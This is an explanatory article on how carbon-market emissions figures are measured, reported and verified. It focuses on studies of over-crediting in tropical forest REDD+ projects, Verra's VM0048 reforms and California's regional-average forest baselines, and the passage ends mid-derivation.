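# Measurement, reporting and verification failures in carbon markets

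## How carbon markets turn reported data into tradable tonnes

In a carbon market, companies and governments trade permits to emit greenhouse gases, or claims to have prevented emissions. The unit is one tonne of carbon dioxide equivalent, which is a tonne of carbon dioxide or the amount of another gas that would warm the climate as much. The usual argument for trading is that it lowers the cost of cutting emissions. A firm that can cut emissions cheaply cuts more than it needs to and sells the surplus to a firm for which cutting is expensive.

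A buyer of avoided carbon dioxide receives a serial number in a database and, unlike a buyer of coal, cannot weigh the purchase. Whether the serial number represents carbon dioxide that was actually avoided depends on measurement, reporting and verification (MRV), the steps of producing an emissions figure, submitting it and having it checked. An MRV failure occurs when a materially wrong figure gets through those steps.

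### Allowances and credits

Carbon markets come in two designs. In cap-and-trade, a government limits the total emissions of a group of plants and issues a matching number of allowances, each permitting one tonne of emissions. At the end of each period, every plant reports its emissions and surrenders one allowance for each tonne. Plants with spare allowances can sell them to plants that need more.

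Crediting has no cap. A project developer, such as a company that hands out efficient stoves or a landowner who agrees not to clear a forest, earns one carbon credit for each tonne the project avoids or removes, and sells it to someone who wants to count it against their own emissions. Some governments link the two designs by letting plants surrender credits in place of allowances, so a credit for a tonne that was never avoided or removed can still permit a plant to emit one.

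The arithmetic under cap-and-trade is mostly this:

emissions = activity × emission factor

Activity is the quantity of whatever causes the emissions, such as tonnes of coal burned. The emission factor is the emissions assumed per unit of activity. For coal, it follows from chemistry. If the coal is 55% carbon by weight and 99% of that carbon burns, each tonne of coal yields 0.55 × 0.99 × 44/12, or about 2.0 tonnes of carbon dioxide (44/12 is the weight of a carbon dioxide molecule relative to its carbon atom). A plant that burns a million tonnes of this coal owes about two million allowances. Both terms describe something that physically happened, so a sceptic with access to the site can check them by weighing the coal, sending a sample to a second laboratory, or putting an instrument in the smokestack. Errors also affect the total proportionally, so a factor that is 5% too low makes the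 total 5% too low.

Crediting uses a subtraction:

credits = baseline emissions − project emissions − leakage

Project emissions are what the site emitted with the project in place. Leakage is emissions that the project displaced elsewhere, as when loggers shut out of one valley move to the next. Both can be hard to estimate, but both took place. Baseline emissions are the crediting scheme's accepted estimate of the counterfactual, meaning what would have been emitted without the project. Nobody can measure the counterfactual because it never happened. Evaluators can only estimate it by comparing the project with similar places that had none, and these estimates vary in quality and carry a margin of error.

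Subtraction also magnifies errors. Suppose a scheme accepts a baseline of 500,000 tonnes for a project that emitted 300,000 and displaced 50,000 elsewhere. The developer receives 150,000 credits. If the true counterfactual was 400,000 tonnes, the project saved only 50,000, so a baseline that was 25% too high produced three times as many credits as it should have. The over-crediting ratio is the reduction credited divided by the reduction an independent evaluation supports. In the extreme case, the project changed nothing, for example because the owner of a forest never meant to clear it. Such a project lacks additionality, the property of a reduction that would not have happened without the project, and none of its credits represents a real reduction.

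Cap-and-trade also involves some counterfactual reasoning, because a government that gives allowances away has to decide how many each plant should get. But the number of allowances a plant owes at the end of the year depends on its actual emissions, which can be measured.

### One figure, from a kitchen to a balance sheet

Suppose a company has put efficient stoves in 50,000 rural homes and needs to know how much firewood a household burned before the stove arrived. Its survey gives an average of 2.5 tonnes a year. That figure then goes through the following steps.

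1. Interviewers visit a sample of homes, and ask about the firewood or weigh it. The company pays them. The families know best whether 2.5 tonnes is right, but they are unlikely ever to see the result. An extra 0.1 tonne in the average would add 5,000 tonnes of firewood a year to the project's baseline.
2. The company, or a consultant it pays, enters the average in a monitoring report along with the other inputs that the rules require. Anyone with the raw survey sheets could redo the sum, though in practice that mostly means the company and its auditor.
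3. That auditor, the verifier, reads the report, checks the calculations and perhaps revisits some homes. No outsider is better placed to find an error. But the company usually chose the verifier, pays its fee and can hire another one next time, an arrangement that an experiment in Gujarat, India, found to distort what auditors report.
4. A standard body, the organisation that writes the crediting rules, reviews the documents and issues the credits. Verra, a US non-profit, is one of these. Standard bodies commonly charge developers a fee per credit, so a larger count brings in more money, although a scandal could cost them far more. Their staff can notice a figure out of line with other projects. They rarely see a kitchen.
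5. A registry gives each credit a serial number and records who owns it, with account holders' fees covering the cost. This catches a seller who tries to sell the same credit twice. It is no help with firewood.
6. A buyer pays for the credit and eventually retires it, which means cancelling it in order to claim the tonne. By now the 2.5 has disappeared into a total. The final user may also be several hands away from the developer: in a survey of 48 developers and intermediaries, Ecosystem Marketplace's *Market Insights Brief* (2026) found that credits for avoided emissions typically go through intermediaries first.

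A power plant's emissions figure goes through fewer steps. The operator's staff or a contract laboratory test the coal, the operator files a report, a verifier checks it (often at the operator's expense), and a government regulator collects the allowances. The regulator can enter the site, demand fuel invoices and impose fines, which no standards body can do. Unlike a project that sells credits, a plant gains from a low figure. Whoever buys its spare allowances has no reason to care how well it measured, because an allowance is a government permit that stays valid even if the plant under-reports and real emissions exceed the cap.

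In most trades, customers do much of the checking. Someone who pays for 100 tonnes of coal and receives 90 will complain. Crediting mostly lacks this check because a generous count can suit both sides. The developer has more to sell, and the buyer, who wants to report lower net emissions or meet a legal duty cheaply, finds more tonnes on offer at a lower price. On paper, each of those tonnes offsets as much as one with a careful baseline. The generous count harms people who live with the warming and stricter developers who must compete with cheap tonnes, but neither group is a party to the sale.

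Buyers seem to care somewhat about the quality of credits, since they fear bad publicity and prices vary. *COP31 Carbon Market Reality Check* (Kizhakedath, 2026) lists credits from REDD+ (programmes that pay for reducing emissions from deforestation and forest degradation) at $0.15 to $9.20 a tonne in November 2026, against $15 to $18 for cookstove credits that the trade regarded as high-integrity in 2025. Kizhakedath also warns that a low price does not prove fraud, nor a high one quality. A buyer who pays more is still relying on someone else's quality label. Sellers in the Ecosystem Marketplace survey named price and the buyer's readiness as the most common obstacles to a deal, which doesn't suggest that buyers spend much effort disputing baselines, though sellers may not be the best source on this.

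### Four ways for a figure to be wrong

Outside observers can't tell what caused an inflated figure by looking at the figure alone. An over-crediting ratio of three, for example, could have any of four causes, which call for different remedies.

Honest measurement error is the most familiar cause of inaccurate data. A scale may drift, a sample of homes may happen to include several large families, or a laboratory may mix up two samples. Random errors like these make some results too high and others too low, so they tend to cancel out over many projects. Consistent error in one direction therefore points to a flaw in the method or another cause.

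A developer can overstate a project's credits without breaking any rule or using an indefensible input. Crediting rules often let the developer choose the comparison area, model or default value, and the developer can calculate the result under each option before choosing. Suppose the rules permit five methods, each correct on average, with independent, normally distributed errors whose standard deviation is 20%. A developer who always picks the highest of the five results will overestimate the true figure by about 23% on average.

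Adverse selection occurs when a crediting rule mostly attracts the participants it over-credits. A scheme might assume that every landfill would leak 100 tonnes of gas a year without a project, when the real amounts range from 70 to 130 and average 100. The owner of a 70-tonne landfill can collect 30 credits for doing nothing. The owner of a 130-tonne landfill would have to cut 30 tonnes before earning any credits, and so stays out. The 100-tonne assumption matches the national average but is too high for the landfills that join, even if all their owners report truthfully.

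Falsification means that somebody submits a figure they know to be untrue, for example by inventing an interview or altering a laboratory report. It is the only one of the four that is plainly fraud. Because it depends on what the person knew, it usually takes an investigation or a court to establish, and until then it is an allegation.

Verifiers check a report against the rules. A diligent verifier may catch a faulty scale or a forged document, but has to approve a flattering method that the rules permit, as well as the 70-tonne landfill. Only whoever writes the rules can fix those last two problems, by narrowing the choice of methods or by setting baselines that fit each site.

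### The markets in late 2026

Regulated schemes involve by far the most money. Governments raised over $107 billion from carbon pricing in 2025, up from less than $30 billion in 2016, according to the World Bank's *Direct carbon pricing covers nearly one third of global emissions* (2026). That total includes carbon taxes, which use the same kind of emissions report as cap-and-trade. The World Bank's *State and Trends of Carbon Pricing 2026* (2026) counts 87 policies, which together put a direct price on nearly 30% of the world's greenhouse gas emissions. Reuters (2026) lists India, Japan, Mauritania, Serbia and Vietnam as the countries with new trading systems or taxes.

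In the voluntary market, companies buy credits that no law requires them to buy, usually to support a public climate claim. Kizhakedath, drawing on the price-reporting firm Fastmarkets, reports that retirements across seven major registries fell from 174.5 million tonnes in 2024 to about 169 million in 2025. The largest identified user was the oil company Shell, with 9.75 million tonnes.

Article 6 of the 2015 Paris Agreement governs carbon trading between countries and has two tracks (Mayer Brown, *COP30 Approves Key Decisions on Paris Agreement Market Mechanisms*, 2025). Article 6.2 lets governments transfer emission reductions directly to one another, in units called internationally transferred mitigation outcomes (ITMOs). Article 6.4 creates a central crediting mechanism under a UN Supervisory Body, which replaces the Kyoto Protocol's Clean Development Mechanism. *Integrity, transparency,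 accountability and inclusivity in the focus* (Schneider, 2025) reports that governments decided in 2025 to close the old mechanism in stages over two years. The new mechanism has issued its first credits, for a project in Myanmar with alleged links to the country's military junta.

Article 6.2 adds a safeguard that the voluntary market mostly lacks. A government that sells a tonne must add it back to its own emissions account, so that two countries do not both claim it. If the tonne was never real, the seller must still add it back and then find another reduction to meet its national target. This should make host governments wary of inflated counts, but only where the target is hard to meet. Delegates at COP30, the UN climate conference held in Belém, Brazil, in November 2025, discussed how to prevent overselling, according to Oxford University's Smith School.

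Checking under Article 6.2 relies heavily on disclosure. Governments report on their own deals, and expert reviewers compare the reports with the agreed requirements. Under rules from the 2024 conference, countries must publish information when they formally approve units for use, and any inconsistencies that reviewers find become public. Scoop's *COP29* welcomed both provisions but still saw significant shortcomings in the rules. The Smith School describes inconsistencies found in the first round of reviews. A draft decision at COP30 would have barred countries from transferring units with unresolved inconsistencies, a so-called red card, but governments left it out of the final text. Buyers will therefore have to do their own due diligence, "because the UN will not do it for them", as Howorth put it in Clifford Chance's *What happened at COP30* (2025). Howorth doubts that the omission matters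 much and expects the market to shun units that do not comply. That expectation relies on buyers, who are the weakest check in the chain, though careful buyers can at least consult the public list of inconsistencies.

A year later, at COP31 in Antalya, Turkey, a new report again found weaknesses in transparency, accountability and environmental integrity under Article 6 (B&FT, *Carbon markets face scrutiny over transparency, accountability gaps*, 2026). Delegates adopted many separate items, but the conference ended without its planned overall agreement, the "Antalya pact" (Carbon Brief, *COP31*, 2026). Smaller groups of governments went ahead with their own initiatives. China, Türkiye and Ethiopia urged others to improve the governance of carbon credits (People's Daily Online, *China, Türkiye, Ethiopia launch carbon crediting initiative at COP31*, 2026). A coalition of regulated markets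 that China, Brazil and the EU founded in 2025 adopted a declaration and made MRV one of its three areas of technical work (Zhang and Wang, *碳排放权交易市场开放联盟通过《COP31宣言》*, 2026).

Countries have transferred very few credits under Article 6.2 so far. Kizhakedath cites estimates from an industry report that 2.36 billion tonnes of Article 6 credits could be available by 2030. Governments have contracted to buy about 53 million tonnes, or 2.2% of that total. They have transferred 151,566 tonnes, about 0.3% of the contracted amount.

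## Tropical forest credits and the forecast of deforestation

The baseline of a REDD+ project is an estimate of how much forest would have been cleared without the project. For most of the market's history, developers made this estimate themselves under Verra's rules. Many credits depended on these estimates. *Action needed to make carbon offsets from tropical forest conservation work* (West, Wunder and colleagues, 2023) reports that REDD+ projects supplied two-thirds of the 227.7 million land-use credits (excluding agriculture) traded in 2021.

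### How a project earned its credits

Most first-generation projects followed one of four Verra methodologies (VM0006, VM0007, VM0009 and VM0015). Swinfield, Williams and colleagues (2026) compare the four in *Learning lessons from over-crediting to ensure additionality in forest carbon credits*. The methodologies differ in detail, but a project under any of them went through roughly these steps.

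1. The developer drew a boundary around land that had been forest for at least ten years.
2. The developer picked a reference area, a second piece of land meant to show how quickly people clear forest of this kind. VM0006 and VM0015 required its exposure to the drivers of deforestation to lie within 10% of the range found inside the project, and VM0007 allowed 20%. VM0009 had no defined test of similarity.
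3. From satellite images, the developer measured how much forest the reference area had lost over a historical period, which usually began five to ten years before the project.
4. The developer turned that history into a forecast for the project area. Depending on the methodology, this could mean carrying forward the historical average, fitting a line or curve to the trend, or running a simulation. The forecast was an ex ante estimate, one made before the period it covers. It became the baseline and normally stayed in force for ten years.
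5. Every one to five years, the developer measured the actual loss inside the project and subtracted it from the baseline. After converting hectares into tonnes of carbon dioxide and deducting leakage, the developer submitted the result to a verifier, and Verra issued the credits.

Suppose a project covers 100,000 hectares. The baseline forecasts a loss of 1.0% a year, or 1,000 hectares. Satellite images show that the project lost 0.2%, or 200 hectares, so the developer earns credits for 800 hectares a year. An evaluator later finds that similar forests without a project lost 0.4%, which would be 400 hectares here. On that evidence, the project halved deforestation, saving 200 hectares, and the over-crediting ratio is 800/200 = 4. If the project had changed nothing and lost 400 hectares, the developer would still have earned credits for 600.

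A verifier can compare the deforestation that occurred with satellite images, but can only check that the baseline, the forecast of deforestation without the project, followed the methodology. The methodologies allowed widely different baselines, and developers could choose which methodology to use. West, Bomfim and Haya (2024), in *Methodological issues with deforestation baselines compromise the integrity of carbon offsets*, rebuilt the baselines of four projects under each of four methodologies. On average, a project's highest baseline was more than 14 times its lowest.

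### Measuring against forests without a project

Evaluators test a baseline by comparing it with the deforestation that later occurred in similar forests without a project. Most use synthetic control or matching.

A synthetic control is a weighted average of several places. The evaluator collects a pool of candidates, called donors, and searches for the weights that best reproduce the project area's own deforestation in the years before the project began, along with features such as slope and distance to towns. The weights then stay fixed. If w₁, w₂ and so on are the weights, and D₁, D₂ and so on are the losses in each donor after the start date, then

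counterfactual loss = w₁D₁ + w₂D₂ + …

The counterfactual is a loss of 0.4% a year, as in the example above, if one donor lost 0.5% of its forest a year and has a weight of 0.6, and another lost 0.25% and has a weight of 0.4. The evaluator then repeats the exercise on places that never had a project, to see how large a gap chance could produce. Any gap in these placebo tests is noise, so a project's result is weak evidence unless its gap is clearly larger than theirs.

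Matching compares much smaller pieces of land. In PACT, the version that Swinfield and colleagues use, software samples points inside the project and pairs each with a similar 30-metre square outside it. The square must be in the same country and ecological region, and must have had the same type of land cover when the project started and five and ten years earlier. Among the squares that qualify, the software picks the closest match in elevation, slope, travel time to a town with a health facility, and the amount of forest nearby. It excludes land within 5 kilometres of a REDD+ project, where displaced clearing could distort the comparison. The project's estimated effect is the difference in forest loss between the sampled points and their matched squares.

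With either technique, the comparison forests are measured over the same years as the project. If crop prices fall or a government cracks down on illegal clearing, deforestation changes in those forests too, whereas a forecast made years earlier does not reflect the change. The weakness is that two forests can match on every variable in the dataset and still differ in some way that nobody measured.

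### What the evaluations found

In *Overstated carbon emission reductions from voluntary REDD+ projects in the Brazilian Amazon*, West, Börner and colleagues (2020) applied synthetic controls to 12 projects. Deforestation was consistently lower than in the control at four of them, and only one of those results, for the Maísa project, stood out from the placebo tests. Reductions were overstated partly because 11 of the 12 baselines carried forward past deforestation, although national policy had helped cut Brazil's deforestation steeply between 2004 and 2012. Projects could therefore earn credits for the government's success. The exception was the Suruí project, in an indigenous territory, whose developers had built a model with the community instead of extrapolating. Its baseline was lower than the loss in its synthetic control.

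The 2023 study by West and colleagues covered 26 project sites in Peru, Colombia, Cambodia and three African countries. None of these countries had seen a fall in deforestation like Brazil's, yet most baselines were still far above the forest loss in the controls. The preprint reports some evidence of reduced deforestation at six sites. The published version raised this to eight, according to Verra's *A non-dogmatic critique of West et al. (2023)* (2023). For the 18 projects with enough data, developers had forecast up to 89 million credits by 2020, and the preprint estimates that about 5.5 million of those would represent additional reductions.

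In January 2023, before the study's formal publication, the Guardian reported that more than 90% of Verra's rainforest credits were worthless. According to the Cambridge Centre for Carbon Credits in *Don't throw the baby out with the bathwater*, the investigation relied on work by West's team and a second group. The second group's results do not fit the word "worthless" well. In *A global evaluation of the effectiveness of voluntary REDD+ projects*, Guizar-Coutiño, Jones and colleagues (2022) had found 47% less deforestation inside 40 projects than on matched land outside, although the reduction was small in absolute terms. Lead researchers from both groups then signed a letter to *Science* arguing that forest credits could still be valuable if they became more credible.

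In *Tropical forest carbon offsets deliver partial gains amid persistent over-crediting*, Tang, Yang and colleagues (2025) used synthetic controls to assess 52 projects, some of which they split up, for a total of 66 units. Deforestation was significantly lower than in the controls in 21 units and higher in 11, according to a summary by iDiv, a German biodiversity institute where one of the team works. Some Brazilian projects did very well. In Colombia, most developers had assumed a risk of deforestation more than ten times what the team estimated.

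Reports of this study usually quote the figure 13.2%, which the abstract describes as the share of "tradable credits" that counterfactual analysis supports. iDiv also gives totals for the 48 projects with public credit data: up to 228 million credits issued by the end of 2022, 127 million of them used, and about 35 million likely to represent real reductions. But 35 million is 15% of 228 million, and a share of 13.2% would require a total of about 265 million. "Tradable" therefore seems to mean something other than "issued by the end of 2022", but iDiv does not define it. One credit in seven or eight is a fair reading. The study's other well-known figure, 19%, is the share that met their reported emissions targets. A picture caption in iDiv's summary misdescribes it as the share that "achieved measurable impact", which conflicts with the 21 units out of 66.

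The synthesis by Swinfield and colleagues, published in *Nature Communications* in April 2026, combines most of this work. It covers six ex post evaluations of 44 projects, 45% of those that had produced credits by 2020. Five of the six evaluations share authors with the synthesis, and the sixth comes from Tang's team, so their agreement does not come from six independent groups.

Averaged across evaluations, 36 of the 44 projects reduced deforestation, 12 of them by a statistically significant margin. The other eight lost more forest than their controls, one of them significantly. Most projects therefore probably helped reduce deforestation, though the evidence for any particular one is often weak. The evidence of over-crediting is stronger. Among the 42 projects with more than one evaluation, 32 had claimed significantly more avoided deforestation than the evaluations supported. Three of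 the 44, two in Madagascar and one in Peru, had claimed too little.

Swinfield and colleagues give two over-crediting ratios, both based on hectares rather than tonnes. The mean project ratio is 4.1, with a 95% interval of 2.7 to 7.0. It counts every project equally and excludes the eight with no reduction in deforestation, for which a ratio can't be calculated. The aggregate ratio is 10.7, with an interval of 5.4 to 26.5. It divides the total avoided deforestation that developers claimed by the total that the evaluations support, so the largest projects dominate it and the eight with no reduction raise it. The aggregate ratio is more relevant to the atmosphere because the largest projects also sold the most credits, but it is a poor guide to a typical project. Without the nine largest issuers, the over-crediting ratio was around 4.0. The aggregate ratio's wide interval probably also reflects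 its dependence on a few large projects.

### Where the excess came from

To find the source of the gap, Swinfield and colleagues examined 17 projects whose documents included a usable map of the reference area. Although the reference area for project 958 in Peru was right next to the project, the average journey to a town with a health facility took 13.8 hours from the reference area and 25.5 hours from the project. Forest covered 78% of the reference area at the start of the historical period, compared with 95% of the project area when the project began. People tend to clear forest that is easy to reach or near existing clearings. In the other projects too, reference areas were generally easier to reach and had less forest than the project areas.

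The team then started with the PACT estimate for these 17 projects, an avoided loss of 0.18% a year. They replaced its inputs with the developers' inputs, one at a time, until they reached the credited figure of 0.95%.

| Change made to the estimate | Avoided loss, % a year | Share of the gap |
|---|---|---|
| None: matched controls, with all loss measured on a public European map | 0.18 | |
| Use developers' own measurements of loss inside the project | 0.20 | +2% |
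| Use developers' reference areas instead of matched controls | 0.64 | +57% |
| Scale down loss in reference areas to allow for developers' maps | 0.35 | −37% |
| Use developers' ex ante forecasts | 0.95 | +78% |

The positive shares add up to 137%, and the negative entry, which is inferred, brings the total to 100%. Developers' maps showed less deforestation inside projects than the European map did, with a median ratio of 0.58. The documents did not report deforestation in the reference areas, so the team assumed that developers' maps would have missed as much there. This assumption lowers the starting point for the forecasts and increases the share of the gap attributed to forecasting. Without it, forecasting would account for the step from 0.64% to 0.95%, about 40% of the gap instead of 78%.

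With only 17 projects, most of the separate effects were not statistically significant, although the overall difference between 0.18% and 0.95% was. For example, reference areas lost 0.69% of their forest a year and matched controls lost 0.41%, but that difference could be due to chance. The exercise gives fairly good evidence that the maps of the project areas did not cause the overall difference. It is much less clear how much of it came from the reference areas and how much from the forecasts.

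Intent also cannot be inferred from the numbers. West and colleagues suggest three explanations for the high baselines in their 2023 study: poor foresight, baselines that stayed fixed while conditions changed, and deliberate inflation to sell more credits. Swinfield and colleagues found that for most projects another approved methodology, or the same one with different settings, could have produced a more credible figure. This is consistent with developers choosing flattering options within the rules, or with developers sincerely believing that their forest was in danger and choosing the model that matched that belief, neither of which would be falsification. Some of the excess did not depend on the choice of model, because conservation projects tend to be on remote land that few people were about to clear.

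### The dispute over maps, methods and local knowledge

Verra and several scientists, some with ties to the industry, have contested these findings in detail. The most technical reply, *Serious errors impair an assessment of forest carbon projects* (Mitchard, Carstairs and colleagues, 2023), calls for the retraction or heavy revision of the 2023 study by West's team. Its argument deserves an answer, even though its lead author works for Space Intelligence, a mapping firm, and one co-author belonged to a Verra advisory group. Verra has since picked Space Intelligence as one of the firms that will make its new deforestation maps.

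Their main target is Global Forest Change, the worldwide satellite map that West's team used. The map misses some deforestation and reports some that did not happen. If both error rates are the same in the project and its control, then

measured difference = true difference × (detection rate − false-alarm rate)

For wet tropical forest, the map's producers report a detection rate of 0.83 and a false-alarm rate of 0.002, which would make the measured benefit of a project about 17% too small. A study of drier African regions found rates of 0.19 and 0.08, which would make it 89% too small.

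Swinfield and colleagues tested the claim that public maps generally show less deforestation than developers' own. In 36 project areas, the European map of moist tropical forests showed a median loss of 0.26% a year, and the developers' maps showed 0.17%. When the team counted degraded forest as forest and only long-term clearing as loss, the maps no longer differed significantly. Under either definition, the public map did not miss deforestation that developers had caught.

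This settles most of the argument for moist forests, where even the 17% error would raise a project's measured benefit by only about a fifth. The question remains more open for dry African woodland, because the European map does not cover it and the team did not test Global Forest Change itself. The error rates that Mitchard and colleagues cite for this woodland could change the conclusions about particular projects in Tanzania or Zambia, but they can't explain the results in Peru, Colombia or Brazil.

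Mitchard and colleagues also found what they consider two calculation errors. West's team compared their estimate with the 89 million credits that developers had forecast, although Verra had issued only about 65 million to those projects. West's team also included deforestation from before the projects began when calculating credits per hectare. Correcting both would raise the supported share from 6.1% to 9.8%. The first point in particular seems right, since only issued credits can offset emissions, but about nine in ten credits would remain unsupported after both corrections.

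Verra has also argued that the evaluations contradict each other. Its technical review, reproduced by ClimatePartner, gives the example of 12 Brazilian projects that West's team and Guizar-Coutiño's team had both studied. West's team found lower deforestation in 33% of them, and Guizar-Coutiño's team in 92%. Much of this disagreement is about whether small effects fall just above or just below zero. In the example of the 100,000-hectare project, one evaluator might put the counterfactual at 0.4% and another at 0.15%, against an observed loss of 0.2%. They would disagree about whether the project did any good but agree that the baseline of 1.0% was far too high. Rau and colleagues (2025) cite studies in which 7% to 25% of credits represented genuine reductions, which means roughly 14 to 4 credits were issued for each genuine one.

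The complaint is stronger for single projects. When Mitchard and colleagues repeated the 2023 analysis without one of its filters for choosing donors, the result reversed for seven sites. One Colombian project went from 7,000 hectares less deforestation than its control to 2,500 hectares more. They also applied two stricter tests of whether the controls had tracked the projects before the start date, and 24 of 30 sites failed at least one. It is therefore better to value a project's credits using more than one estimate. Averaging several evaluations, as the 2026 synthesis does, reduces the problem but doesn't remove it.

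The objection that evaluators found hardest to answer was that their synthetic controls left out local drivers of deforestation, such as farming practices and access to markets. Verra made this argument and added that some controls were hundreds of kilometres away. On this account, developers choose forests that they know are under threat. If that is true, and the evaluators' data do not capture the threat, the controls will face less danger than the project's forest, and the project will look less effective than it was. Mitchard and colleagues give the example of a project in the Democratic Republic of Congo that lay entirely within a logging concession and aimed to stop the logging from starting. None of its four controls had any logging concession, and three were in savanna.

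Nobody can measure a factor that they have not identified, but it is possible to work out how strong it would have to be. Statisticians did this in the 1950s, when R. A. Fisher proposed that a genetic trait might cause people both to smoke and to develop lung cancer. Smokers had nine times the risk, and Jerome Cornfield and colleagues showed that such a trait would have to be nine times as common among smokers to explain it. Guizar-Coutiño, Nicholson and colleagues (2026), in *Unobserved confounders cannot explain over-crediting in avoided deforestation carbon projects*, applied the same idea to forests. (A confounder is a factor that affects both where projects are and how much forest disappears.)

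The team had comparable data for 23 projects, which had claimed 3.9 times as much avoided deforestation as the team's matching estimates supported. The strongest measurable confounder was accessibility, defined as travel time to the nearest urban centre. The team then recalculated, assuming a hidden factor that was as closely linked as accessibility to both project location and deforestation, and that always worked in the projects' favour.

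| Assumed strength of the hidden factor | Projects, of 23, that still claimed too much |
|---|---|
| No hidden factor | 18 |
| As strong as accessibility | 13 |
| Twice as strong | 8 |
| Three times as strong | 6 |

The paper's title is firmer than the results in this table. A hidden factor twice as strong as accessibility would account for the discrepancy at most of the projects. But it would have to be present at many projects and have an effect in the same direction at each, and Guizar-Coutiño and colleagues know of no proposed variable nearly that strong. They conclude that hidden factors may account for the discrepancy at a few projects but are unlikely to account for the general pattern. That seems a fair reading, although 33 of the 36 projects in their main analysis are in the Americas. The Congolese logging concession might well be one of the few projects where a hidden factor accounts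 for the discrepancy.

In 2023 Verra objected that West's team had studied only 24 of 93 registered projects. Later studies of 52 and 44 projects found the same problem, which weakens the objection.

### What VM0048 changes

Verra released a new methodology, VM0048, in November 2023, and maintains that it had decided on the update before the Guardian's report. The new rules remove most of developers' control over the baseline. Firms under contract to Verra measure past deforestation across a whole jurisdiction (a country, state or province). They then map the risk of clearing and distribute the jurisdiction's expected deforestation according to that risk. Each project receives the share that falls inside its boundary. Developers no longer choose a reference area, and they cannot all claim that their forest is the most threatened in the region, because the shares have to add up to the jurisdiction's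 total.

Two smaller changes also help. Baselines now last six years instead of ten, and Verra's *VM0048 Reducing Emissions from Deforestation and Forest Degradation* (2023) forbids developers from arbitrarily excluding patches of forest from the project area, such as those next to a village, where clearing is likely and would reduce the credits.

Swinfield and colleagues regard the independent data providers as a substantial improvement because these firms have no direct stake in the number of credits. Verra, which hires them, may have one. The baseline is also still a forecast that carries forward the historical average of deforestation. In places without a project, actual deforestation has differed from such forecasts by as much as 100%.

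The reliance on forecasts looks rather odd given the timetable in Verra's *Activity Data Availability*. For the Brazilian state of Pará, the baseline for 2019 to 2024 is a forecast based on deforestation between 2009 and 2018. Verra made the final data available to developers in June 2025, after the forecast period had ended and when satellite images of the actual deforestation already existed.

Verra argues that forecast errors cancel out, with over-crediting in one place offsetting under-crediting in another. It was responding to four dissenters on a 26-member expert panel of the Integrity Council for the Voluntary Carbon Market, which sets a quality standard for credits and had approved VM0048. The dissenters worried that developers would join mainly where the baseline is too generous, like the owner of the 70-tonne landfill. Verra replied that developers could do this only with much better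 information about deforestation risk than its own maps contain, which it considers unlikely. But in its 2023 critique of West's team, Verra had defended reference areas by saying that developers chose them using local knowledge and information from the ground. The two arguments seem hard to reconcile. Verra's other points, that no forecaster has perfect foresight and that regular updates limit the damage, are more convincing.

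Developers also still select the figures for carbon stored per hectare and measure deforestation inside their own projects, according to *VM0048 after two years* (2026), a commentary by the carbon credit rating firm Calyx Global. Most of the risk maps also leave out land use and ownership. A well-guarded state reserve at the edge of a deforestation frontier may therefore appear to be at as much risk as the unguarded forest beside it.

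Calyx Global compared the old and new baselines of 15 established Brazilian projects and expects the change to cut credits by about 40% on average, with cuts of 90% or more for some projects and small increases for a few. A 40% cut would lower an over-crediting ratio of 4 to 2.4. These 15 projects may have had higher or lower ratios, so the comparison is only a rough guide.

As of April 2026, Verra had not issued any credits under the new rules. All 97 existing projects of this type were due to switch to those rules at their next verification after maps became available, but some developers had requested verification early enough to use their old baselines once more. Calyx Global expected three of five Peruvian projects then seeking verification to use the new maps, and none of four in the Brazilian states of Amazonas, Acre and Rondônia.

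### The case for crediting ex post

Swinfield and colleagues propose issuing credits only against a counterfactual estimated afterwards, from matched forests over the same years. Developers would not have to wait longer for their credits, because Verra already issues them only after measuring loss inside the project. Newer methodologies for planting trees and managing timber forests have begun to use this approach.

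But developers could not know in advance how many credits a successful project would earn. Suppose the 100,000-hectare project keeps its loss at 0.2%, as planned, but the government starts to enforce its forest laws and the loss in comparable forests falls from 0.4% to 0.25%. The project's credits would drop from 200 hectares' worth to 50, through no fault of the developer. The lower figure would correctly reflect the project's effect on emissions, but the possibility of such a drop is a serious risk for investors. West and colleagues acknowledged in 2020 that crediting rules have to guard against both overstated claims and excessive risk to conservation investors. Buyers could spread the risk by holding credits from many projects, but this does not help a community with a single forest.

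Ex post baselines would have problems too. West and colleagues warn that suitable control sites may not exist for every project, or may run out over several decades. Someone could also deliberately damage the control forests to make a project look better, though this should be harder with thousands of small matched plots across a country than with a single neighboring reference area. An evaluator's choice of controls can still change a project's result, as the reversals in the 2023 analysis showed, so the rules would have to set the method before anyone knew which version would pay the most.

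Under either approach, developers will have far fewer credits to sell, and the market has already shrunk. According to Swinfield and colleagues, the controversy contributed to a fall of more than $1.1 billion in the value of the voluntary carbon market in 2023, and the market contracted again in 2024. By April 2026 it was worth about a quarter of its 2022 high of $2 billion, the University of Cambridge reports in *Carbon credits have enabled vital protection of tropical forests*. It is unclear how much of this decline was due to the research.

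The fall also hurts careful projects. Julia Jones, a co-author of the synthesis, told the University of Cambridge that bad credits do not necessarily mean bad projects. Most of the projects did slow deforestation, even though they sold too many credits, and they still have rangers and communities to pay. A developer who can sell only a quarter as many credits needs four times the price to earn the same income. Fontes, Silva and Platts, of the ratings firm BeZero, warn that some projects could become financially unviable under VM0048 unless prices rise.

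## California and Australia: forest credits based on averages and models

Verra's older rules let developers draw up their own baselines and profit from setting them high. In California's and Australia's own forest schemes, a public agency issues the credits and either sets the benchmark or supplies the growth model. This takes some of the most valuable choices away from developers. Researchers have still found evidence of large-scale over-crediting in both schemes, which they can explain without assuming that anyone falsified data. In both places, industrial plants can use the credits to meet legal limits on their emissions.

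### California's regional averages

California issues forest credits under its cap-and-trade system. The California Air Resources Board (CARB), which runs the system, groups forests by region and broad forest type and publishes the average carbon stored in each group. An owner whose forest holds more than the average can earn credits for the difference, many at the start of the project. In return, the owner agrees to have the stored carbon monitored for 100 years.

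The reasoning is that an owner of well-stocked forest could make money by logging it. The baseline cannot be set below the average, so a developer may assume that the owner would otherwise have logged down to that level, but no further.

A single average causes problems when it covers different types of forest. Suppose a region has equal areas of wet coastal forest, which typically stores 600 tonnes of carbon dioxide per hectare, and dry inland forest, which typically stores 200. The regional average would be 400.

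| Owner | Tonnes stored per hectare | Above typical for that forest | Credits per hectare |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary coastal forest | 600 | 0 | 200 |
| Carefully managed coastal forest | 650 | 50 | 250 |
| Carefully managed inland forest | 250 | 50 | 0 |

The first owner earns 200 credits a hectare without planting a tree or cancelling a harvest. The third has done as much as the second and earns nothing. If C is the carbon on the owner's land, A the regional average and T the typical figure for that type of forest, then

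credits per hectare = C − A = (C − T) + (T − A)

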